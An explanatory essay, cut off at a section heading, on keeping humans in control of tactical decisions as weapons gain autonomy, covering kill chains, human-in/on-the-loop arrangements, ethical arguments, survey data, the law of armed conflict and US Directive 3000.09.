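# Keeping Humans in Control of Tactical Decisions as Weapons Become Autonomous

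## What a tactical decision is and where a human can stand in it

A tactical decision is a choice made in a particular engagement, such as whether to attack this vehicle now or shoot at that incoming object. It is much smaller than the choice to go to war or open a campaign, and the person making it often has only minutes or seconds. Machines have had a share in such decisions since at least the 1970s, when warships began carrying radar-guided guns that can fire at an incoming missile by themselves. Their role has since grown. Software now searches drone video for targets, small drones keep homing on a vehicle after the pilot loses the radio link, and a few weapons reportedly choose their own targets.

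Governments agree that humans should stay in control of autonomous weapons, though they disagree about most other questions on the subject. In September 2026, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons and asked for treaty negotiations. The Russian delegate also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose its form. They were asking for different things, and breaking a single attack into steps helps show what each could mean.

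### The kill chain

Militaries divide an attack into a sequence of steps called a kill chain. A common version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a brigade believes an enemy rocket launcher is hiding in a wooded valley behind the front.

A reconnaissance drone films a valley, and software trained on pictures of launchers finds a target in the video, marking a launcher at the edge of the trees. To fix the target, the drone's computer calculates the launcher's coordinates from the drone's own position and the angle of the camera. When the launcher drives off, the software tracks it by keeping a box around it from frame to frame. Tracking can fail if a similar lorry passes in front, because the box may jump to the lorry.

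The tactical decision is made in the fourth step, target. Somebody has to decide whether the object in the box is a launcher, whether it is worth a munition, and whether the people living nearby make the attack wrong or unlawful. Software can rank the launcher against other targets and propose a weapon for it. To engage, the brigade sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving onto its target. Onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight, a function called terminal guidance. Somebody then assesses the result on video, and if the launcher has survived, the chain begins again.

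Some weapons can already run most of this chain alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes two. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

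The Harpy carries out the fourth step differently from a person. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for UN arms talks, argued that nobody needs to program a machine to judge whether something is a lawful target. It is enough to have the machine react to a signal that civilian objects do not generally give off, or to confine it to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. A person still makes the judgment, but earlier, about a whole class of objects, and without having seen the one the weapon will hit.

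### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy describe the human as in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A 2026 opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, gave the usual definitions. The hunt for the launcher can run in any of these three ways with the same munition.

With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person authorises that attack. The munition circles, the software marks the launcher, and the operator must press a key before the munition strikes. She sees the video, the box around the launcher and perhaps a score for how well the shape matches, and she can look at the road and the houses nearby. She knows which vehicle she is about to hit, but not what the software failed to mark. She can refuse by doing nothing. After authorising the attack, she may still be able to call the munition off while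 the link holds.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The munition now dives as soon as the match is good enough, and the operator gets a warning and an abort key. Her screen may look the same as before, but inaction now has the opposite effect. If she hesitates, is looking at another screen, or loses the radio link, the munition hits whatever is in the box. This arrangement is better in some situations. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot, and The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules people set beforehand.

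With the human out of the loop, nobody can authorise or stop the individual attack. The operator enters a description of the launcher, draws an area on the map, sets a time limit and launches. After that her screen is blank, and she has only what intelligence officers told her before the launch to suggest which vehicle the munition will find. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes this among the uses of autonomy, describing a weapon that selects and engages specific targets the operator did not know of when she activated it. She can prevent an unwanted attack only before launch, by shrinking the area, shortening the time limit or not launching at all. The time limit matters because the facts can change after launch. As the United States pointed out in 2018, even an attack on an authorised target becomes an unintended one if, for instance, the two sides have negotiated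 a cease-fire in the meantime.

The airframe alone doesn't show which of these arrangements is in force. The US arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and says they can carry out a whole mission themselves. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which Just Security reads as a human in the loop. The difference lay in the settings and orders, which a commander can change.

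### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers any weapon that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. (Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but an operator is still, by definition, a person.) A weapon with an abort key can still meet this definition, so the launcher hunt with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. Negotiators at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have provisionally agreed that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW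 GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025).

Under the US definition, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may find, track and identify potential targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to them, as long as the operator makes the selection. A specific group has to be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type, such as a model of tank. A munition ordered to hit four particular launchers is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the order were to hit any launcher in the valley.

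The boundary is less clear once targets move. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's definition leaves open whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation.

These categories also correspond only roughly to the human's place in the loop. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, and in that sense the human is in the loop, but there may be no way to call the missile back after launch.

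A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire. The US Department of Defense's directive covers only weapon systems, so such software appears to fall outside it. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera feeds, and people then validate the targets and allocate munitions. At that peak rate, the platform identifies a new asset about every 50 seconds, day and night.

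Whoever controls the filter in Avengers has a good deal of influence over who dies, even though Ukrainian officials stress that the system is a filter and does not replace human judgment. Imagine that 300 vehicles pass through the valley in a day. With a strict matching threshold, the software lists five as launchers; with a loose one, it lists 40, including several lorries loaded with pipes. The officer who approves attacks can strike items off either list, but she cannot make a decision about a vehicle she never sees. She could be equally careful in both cases and still attack different vehicles because a technician chose a different threshold. Ranking has a similar effect, because a brigade with three munitions left will probably use them on the vehicles at the top of the list.

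*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can influence what commanders decide even if it only draws a common picture of the battlefield and recommends nothing, and that the same is true of every piece of information a person assesses. A scout's report also influences a commander, but the commander can ask the scout what he saw and how sure he is, and a scout does not report a new sighting every 50 seconds.

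### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into the debate through Article 36, a British NGO that works to prevent harm from weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to confusion in British policy. A minister had assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", but the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Both statements could stand because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a minimal sense.

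The NGO Article 36 asked for meaningful control over individual attacks and listed what that requires at a minimum. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has come up as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for what follows. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each need a timely assessment of the target and its surroundings. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, later observed that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". People could then take it to mean control over the weapon, or over some of its functions, which is much easier to achieve.

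US policy deliberately uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States argued in 2018 that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if she only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. It also argued that a machine can sometimes serve human intentions better by taking control away. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands control back once the danger has passed. In the US view, the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon, and less human involvement may be more appropriate for defences against incoming missiles.

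Both camps hold that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to, as Article 36 (2015) insisted. They disagree about whether some minimum of control is always required. Article 36 wants meaningful control over individual attacks in all circumstances. The US standard has no fixed minimum, so the munition that hunts alone in the valley could meet it if senior officials were satisfied with its testing and the limits on where and how long it operates. An outsider has no test to apply for either standard, because "meaningful" has no agreed definition and the department that wants the weapon decides what is "appropriate".

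UN negotiators have since tried to combine control and judgment. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and that the report requires both control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. It adds that in November states gave experts two years to turn the work into an instrument.

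### Present, able to change the outcome, answerable

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from treating three questions as one: whether a human is present when the attack happens, whether that human can change the outcome, and whether the human is answerable for it. Answering yes to one settles very little about the others.

An officer who approves targets from a long list is present, and her signature probably makes her answerable. But she can change the outcome only if she has the time and information to find a reason to refuse, and an approval button does not establish that she has either. It is true that "a human makes the final decision" even if she has never had grounds to turn a target down.

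The commander who launches a munition that searches for targets on its own is in nearly the reverse position. He is absent at the moment of attack and cannot intervene, but he chose the area, the time limit and the target description, and it is reasonable to hold him responsible for those choices. The technician who loosened the threshold for matching objects to that description may have changed the outcome more than either of them, even though he was nowhere near the attack and an inquiry might never identify him.

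The Cipher Brief concludes from Ukraine's experience that accountability cannot rest on an operator's last click under fire, and that forces have to design it into the whole process before that click. That seems right for the officer with the list, who would otherwise be blamed for a choice that other people had largely made. This principle is harder to apply when the facts change between a person's decision and the machine's action. If the swarm chasing the scattered tanks attacks unlawfully, Just Security finds it unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible.

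## Deciding what the human is there to do

A commander who will have to answer for an attack has good reason to want a person involved, but must decide what that person is there to do. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) found three possible jobs in one episode from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E crews set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. In one aircraft the weapons officer was steering a weapon by remote control towards coordinates from an operations centre, watching through an infrared camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later the officer ditched the weapon in an empty field. The recording showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

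Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says the officer filled three roles. He was an essential operator, because the weapon could not have hit its target accurately without him. He was a moral agent, because he judged that destroying the radar did not justify damaging a church. He was also a fail-safe, because he could call off the attack once the facts turned out to be different. Most arguments for keeping people in teams with machines rely on one of these roles, often without naming it, and better software weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

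### The essential operator

An essential operator is there because the weapon works badly without one. The operator needs skill, a live picture, a link with little delay, and enough attention to focus on one weapon at a time. As software improves, this reason for having a person disappears. A GPS-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, and a small drone with terminal guidance doesn't need a pilot at the end of its flight. Once a weapon hits as often without an operator controlling it as with one, the role is obsolete, and anyone left in it mostly adds delay and mistakes.

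Scharre used chess to argue for human-machine teams. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play on the same side. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such pairs beat both people and computers playing alone. But he noted that a person with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move added nothing and might do harm, and he expected the time people needed to be useful to grow until they added nothing however long they had. Chess programs have since largely reached that point. The example therefore supports keeping a person only while the person is better than the machine at some part of the task.

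A human can also be essential to an operation without controlling it, like a soldier who carries ammunition wherever the software sends him. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023) predicts that in key areas of warfare AI will direct several humans, whereas Scharre pictured humans directing several robots.

### The fail-safe

A human operator acting as a fail-safe can alter or halt an attack if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change. She needs to see what the weapon is doing, preferably through something other than the software she is checking. She also needs time to notice a fault, a way to stop the weapon that still works when the software fails, and training that makes her willing to distrust the software.

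One practical reason for keeping people involved is the fear of killing one's own side. Scharre gives the example of a weapon that tests show has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted the potential encounters between Patriot air-defence batteries and friendly forces in the millions. At that error rate, every million encounters would produce about 100 attacks on friendly forces. A person who stops the weapon after its first mistake doesn't lower the error rate, but she keeps one fault from repeating until the ammunition runs out. Scharre compares her to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices collapse.

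Software is also brittle, meaning it can fail abruptly in conditions its designers did not expect. If the enemy hides launchers under a new kind of netting, or one's own side starts driving captured vehicles, the software may misidentify them and still report a high score. Every munition running the same software will then tend to make the same mistake, whereas 20 human crews probably would not all make it. An enemy who finds the fault can exploit it. People have some resistance to such tricks, since an operator who receives target coordinates for her own base is likely to assume somebody has made an error.

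The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, combines both kinds of safeguard. Radars detect and track the incoming round, and the computer marks off a "do not engage" sector around any friendly aircraft, which it can follow more precisely than a person. An operator then confirms that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that the air is clear, and presses a button to authorise the shot. She does no aiming and is there in case a situation arises that nobody programmed for.

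A human operator can no longer act as a fail-safe if the attack ends before she can recognise a fault, or if she loses the link to the weapon. Greater reliability also reduces her value, but more slowly, because even a rare failure can be catastrophic if nobody can interrupt it.

A check at the last moment also leaves earlier mistakes in place. In Kosovo the operations centre had sent the coordinates before the crew could see the church, and the officer caught the error with three seconds to spare. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, analysed recent battlefield operations and warned that concentrating human control on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. A second person might have done more good checking the coordinates at the operations centre than watching the video.

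### The moral agent

A moral agent decides whether the attack is worth the harm it will do to people. To do this, she needs to know who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve, and she must be free to refuse without proving a technical fault.

Scharre's best-known example comes from his own service in Afghanistan, where a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team's hiding place, apparently reporting its position to Taliban fighters. The team did not shoot her. According to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand autonomous weaponry*, he argued that a robot that followed the rules of war would have fired, and he asked how anyone would design a robot to know the difference between what is legal and what is right. Designers could add a rule against shooting small children, but they would have to think of each such case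 before it happened.

Better technology would not obviously make the human's role as moral agent obsolete. In remarks that CNAS published in April 2016, Scharre proposed asking which decisions we would still want humans to make if we had all the technology we could imagine. With that technology, a human would no longer be needed as an essential operator and would have less to do as a fail-safe. Whether a human would still be needed as a moral agent depends on whether one thinks some judgments have to come from a person, and accuracy figures cannot settle that. In some attacks, though, the moral agent has very little to weigh, as when a mortar round is heading for a barracks.

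Senior defence officials' views on how often this judgment is needed have changed, as quotations in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) show. In 2003 the British air marshal Brian Burridge wrote that the law of war creates an expectation that the human at the end of the chain makes the last assessment, and that "those who wrestle with ambiguity" had to stay in the loop. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of North American air defence, told US senators that the military should move to a human on the loop, with machines doing what they can and identifying the key decisions that humans ethically have to make. By 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

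O'Shaughnessy's proposal saves a great deal of human time, but it relies on the machine to detect moral problems. If software had classified the girl in Afghanistan as an enemy scout, nothing would have triggered a referral to a human.

### A human mistake as an argument for humans

Machines also lack context that soldiers pick up without trying. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes this case, starting from an order Ramos gave that wounded two Americans. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. The Rangers had already taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire,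 and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly cost another his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos concludes that a machine should inform such a decision but never make it. He accepts that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he thinks ground combat differs from air or sea combat in a way that more data will not fix. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from behaviour and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns.

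His case supports part of that conclusion. It shows a person immediately taking responsibility, which no machine can do, and it shows why agreeing reports are weaker evidence than they seem when everyone expects the same enemy. It is not evidence that human judgment is more accurate. Ramos had experienced soldiers, air support and radios and was still wrong, and a display of friendly positions, much like C-RAM's protected sector, might have helped him more than further reflection. His claim that machines cannot close the gap is a prediction about technology, and it could be wrong even if an officer should answer for the order, as he argues.

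### The case for leaving the human out

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who may be fighting exhausted, in smoke and among wounded friends. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, even if the enemy destroys it first. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and it need not dismiss new information that contradicts an earlier judgment. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that compares each proposed attack with coded rules and blocks any that would break them. He claims only that such a machine could do better than people, whose record in war is poor, not that it would be perfect.

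This is a serious argument, and pointing to the mistakes machines make does not answer it. If a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battles, anyone who insisted on using soldiers would have to justify the additional deaths. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, similarly argues that leaders who turn down an automated option that would prevent foreseeable harm do not avoid blame by abstaining.

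However, the governor is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the recognition software mistakes a lorry full of pipes for a rocket launcher, the governor will treat the attack as permitted. Comparing the robot with a frightened soldier also favours the robot too much, because someone operating a drone from a distant bunker is in no immediate danger either, even if the aircraft is lost. Much of the restraint Arkin expects from robots comes from removing the soldier from danger, and a force can do that while leaving the decision with a person.

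The same distinction matters for protecting soldiers' lives. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, and evacuating the wounded now takes 24 to 72 hours. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately by making the drones fully autonomous. In late 2025 armed ground robots held Ukrainian frontline positions for 45 days. But people controlled those robots remotely from safe locations, so they are evidence for the value of distance more than of autonomy. Full autonomy saves additional lives mainly where a radio link cannot reach far enough or where jamming cuts it.

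A different argument for autonomy is that people make a fast system work worse. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect humans in an AI-driven kill chain to become bottlenecks, and then to cope by approving decisions in bundles or deferring to the machine. They suggest that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI built only to advise. That is speculative, but they cite a suggestive experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm had selected them. If officers react the same way to targets picked by software, putting a person at the end of the process may add less humanity than its designers expect.

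### Whether someone has to answer for the machine

Even if Arkin turned out to be right about performance, some objections to autonomous weapons would remain, because they don't depend on how often the machine is right.

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) (Article 36 later published a paper with the same title). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible instead. The designers built a machine to make its own choices, and if they warned the army that it might choose badly, blaming them for a particular choice seems unfair. The commander ordered the mission but could neither predict nor control what the machine would do. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing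 it would mean nothing. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires someone we can justly hold responsible for the killing, and that using the weapon is wrong if there is no such person.

The usual reply is that commanders and designers remain answerable for their choices. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon near a village has made a reckless decision, even if she could not foresee which house it would hit. A company that hides a known fault is to blame for hiding it. Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggesting that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do.

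If someone signed a "blank check", accepting blame in advance for whatever the weapon does, a court or a parliament would have somebody to hold to account, and that person might be more careful about approving the weapon. She would not know any more about a particular attack. Sparrow wants someone who deserves the blame, and a volunteer may not deserve it. His argument applies most strongly, though, to machines that have something like reasons of their own. Present-day munitions pose a different problem, since a commander, an approving officer and a technician may each have made part of the choice. A team should therefore be designed so that the person who will answer for the outcome can also set the weapon's limits or refuse the mission, which she may be able to do before launch.

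### Whether a machine may kill a person

The dignity argument objects to a machine doing the killing, even when the target is lawful and someone accepts responsibility. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is strong in some settings, but argues that such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity. On this view, soldiers who kill each other can still recognise each other as people, because someone has considered the enemy and decided there is enough reason to kill him. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person, so sending one to kill the enemy treats him as a pest to clear away.

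*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) replies that the same objection applies to widely accepted weapons. An artillery crew may never see the people its shells kill. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, gives another example in an interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). A fire-and-forget missile that homes in on a radar will destroy it even if the radar is on top of a school. If respect requires a person to consider each victim, the objection applies to much of modern warfare. If it requires only that a person decided to attack targets of that kind, an operator who sets a munition's limits in advance may meet the requirement. Heller (2023) adds that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and controls his emotions.

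The reply rebuts the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful. It is less effective at showing that respect is unimportant, since one could instead conclude that some accepted weapons are worse than people admit. The dispute also matters less in practice than the philosophy suggests. The automatic defences in use when Scharre wrote fired at missiles, rockets and vehicles, and did not target people. He thought the military value of a fully autonomous anti-personnel weapon questionable at best, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a defender to approve each engagement with little delay. The delay from human approval therefore matters least in the attacks where the dignity argument is most persuasive.

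### What the public will accept

Public opinion gives governments a further reason to keep people involved, though not an overwhelming one. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses were lethal, and both the lethal and non-lethal uses ranged from AI advising people to AI acting alone.

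An AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest rating in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

| Average rating, 1–7 | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
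| AI system destroys enemy units by itself | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.05 | 6.17 | 5.71 |

Ratings were about half a point lower in Britain and the United States, and about a fifth of a point lower in Taiwan, for a system that carries out attacks than for one that suggests them. That is a small drop for people who agreed so strongly that machines should never make such decisions. The wording may partly explain it, since the question described a defence system and "enemy units" rather than a drone hunting individuals. More than a fifth of the Americans gave no rating for that use.

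Support depended mostly on what people thought of AI in general. Across the six uses, each additional point on the scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each additional point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with overall support (−0.01). It had a stronger negative association with support for the fully autonomous lethal system alone, which Jungherr and colleagues examined in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Its standardised coefficient, which allows comparison between predictors, was −0.17 for that system and −0.02 for all six uses together. The coefficient for perceived benefits was 0.74.

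The survey cannot show what caused these attitudes, and it did not include countries such as Ukraine, Russia and Israel. Its questions also did not cover how much time or information the human should have. A government could probably reassure many of these respondents by pointing to a person at an approval button, even if that person had no real chance to judge.

### Where each role puts the person

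Once a force has decided which role it wants a person to fill, it can work out where that person should sit and how much work there will be. For example, if a brigade launches 60 loitering munitions a day and each flies for ten minutes, that adds up to ten hours of flight time a day.

If people have to steer the munitions, that adds up to ten hours of hands-on work. Each operator can handle only one at a time, so five in the air at once need five operators, each with a good video link.

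A person acting as a fail-safe watches the same 600 minutes of flight but rarely has to act. If the software goes badly wrong in one attack out of 300, she will have to step in about once every five days. She might supervise several munitions at once, as long as no two fail at the same time, but she has to be watching when one fails and have a working stop control.

The moral agent needs time before authorising each attack, say four minutes to study the target, the houses nearby and the reason for attacking, but she does not need to watch the flight. Reviewing 60 attacks a day would take her four hours, which is manageable if the attacks are spread out. If 30 proposals arrive in one hour, reviewing them would take two hours, so either a second person joins her or each target gets two minutes. She could instead spend an hour in the morning with the intelligence officers, deciding what the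 munitions may attack and where. Her workload would then hardly grow with the number of attacks, but she would never see most of the targets.

Giving all three roles to one person requires fewer staff, but she has to divide her attention among them. She cannot study the houses around the next target while steering a munition at the previous one. The F-15E officer managed to fill all three roles in the nine seconds he had, with one weapon and one target.

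## Finding out what law and policy require

Law and policy limit where the brigade with 60 munitions a day can place its people in the decision process. Every attack has to comply with the law of armed conflict, and the brigade's own government may have stricter rules. International law does not clearly require a human decision before each attack, and US policy does not require one, although many people in the public debate assume that either the law or their government's policy does.

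### Three duties of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on attackers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises these as distinguishing between civilians and combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions to protect them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. Britain, China and Russia have joined it, and although the United States and Israel have not, both accept the three duties in some form as binding customary law.

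Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The launcher in the valley is a military objective, and a lorry is one if it is carrying rockets but not if it is carrying pipes. Software that recognises vehicles by shape can therefore identify a lorry correctly without establishing whether it is a lawful target.

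Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. Suppose the launcher has stopped beside a farmhouse where four people live. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, an officer could reasonably accept the risk to them. If its crew has run out of rockets and is waiting for a tow, she probably could not. The launcher may look the same on video in both cases, and a better recognition score would not help her decide whether the attack is proportionate. The legal test is what she could reasonably expect from the information she had, so a bad outcome alone does not make the attack unlawful.

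The protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. An officer with a drone already over the farmhouse and ten minutes to spare can hardly argue that a second look was not feasible, though the argument might hold if enemy rockets were in the air.

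Article 36 of the same protocol, from which the British NGO takes its name, requires governments acquiring a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. That review covers the weapon in general, so it cannot settle whether a particular munition should have dived on a particular lorry.

### Whether each attack needs its own human decision

The protocol does not mention human approval of individual attacks. Its drafters assumed that people would make those decisions, so the dispute is about what its duties imply now that machines can choose among targets.

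Both sides can agree that the duties belong to people, since a munition cannot plan, decide or stand trial. They disagree about when a person has to carry them out. On the stricter reading, if a munition selects a vehicle at 14:20, somebody must have judged that vehicle and its surroundings at about that time. On the looser reading, the officer who launched it at 14:00 met her duty if she had good reason to expect that anything it found would be a lawful target and that the harm nearby would not be excessive. The United States took the looser view in its 2018 working paper, arguing that a person could judge a class of objects in advance.

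Much then depends on how large a single "attack" can be. If one munition hunts for ten minutes over two square kilometres of closed artillery range, the officer can know more or less what is there. But if twelve munitions hunt for six hours over a district with nine villages, she would have to foresee, for 72 hours of combined flight, who will be on the roads and how valuable each launcher will be when a munition finds it. A single judgment at launch covers the whole operation if it counts as one attack, but if every dive is a separate attack, nobody has made the judgment for any of them. This is why the NGO Article 36 insisted on the words "over individual attacks".

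The duty to cancel seems to favour the stricter reading, because nobody can cancel an attack they cannot see or stop. However, artillery shells are lawful even though gunners cannot recall them, which is a good comparison for munitions that search only briefly. It is a poor one for munitions that search for hours, because they leave far more time than a shell's usual minute or two of flight for a school bus to arrive or a ceasefire to begin.

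Proportionality is harder to settle in advance than distinction, because the value of a target and the number of people near it both change. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, worries that users cannot adequately predict or limit what autonomous weapons do. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

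The United States sees no need for new bans. *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian article, draws on a Newsweek report to describe the US paper for the November 2026 talks. The paper argued that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and that autonomy, properly used, can help forces follow the existing rules and lower the risk to civilians. These benefits are plausible for some weapons, such as one that steers more accurately onto a target an officer has studied. They are less plausible for the twelve munitions over the villages, where the difficulty is the officer's limited knowledge rather than the weapon's accuracy.

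The UN expert group's report of September 2026 shows that governments agree on the general requirement of human control and judgment, which it kept. An earlier draft would also have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, but US and Russian diplomats had that provision removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. The deletion makes it hard to argue that states generally read the law as requiring such review, though it does not prove that the law contains no such duty.

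To justify a strike legally, the officer would need to show what she knew when she last had a real choice, and why it was reasonable to expect the munition to hit a lawful target without excessive harm. An approval button would not be enough to make the strike lawful, and it is not clear that the law requires one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy is much more detailed than the treaty. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already had separate enclosures on testing and on the review of certain weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewriting, told reporters that the 2023 text was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

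The central rule requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Neither passage requires anyone to judge each target.

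Some of the supporting rules are more concrete. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, be able to see the system's state, and know how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and cannot do. For the munition in the valley, these rules require at least a working boundary and time limit, and an officer who knows that the software can misidentify similar lorries.

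#### Which weapons need senior approval

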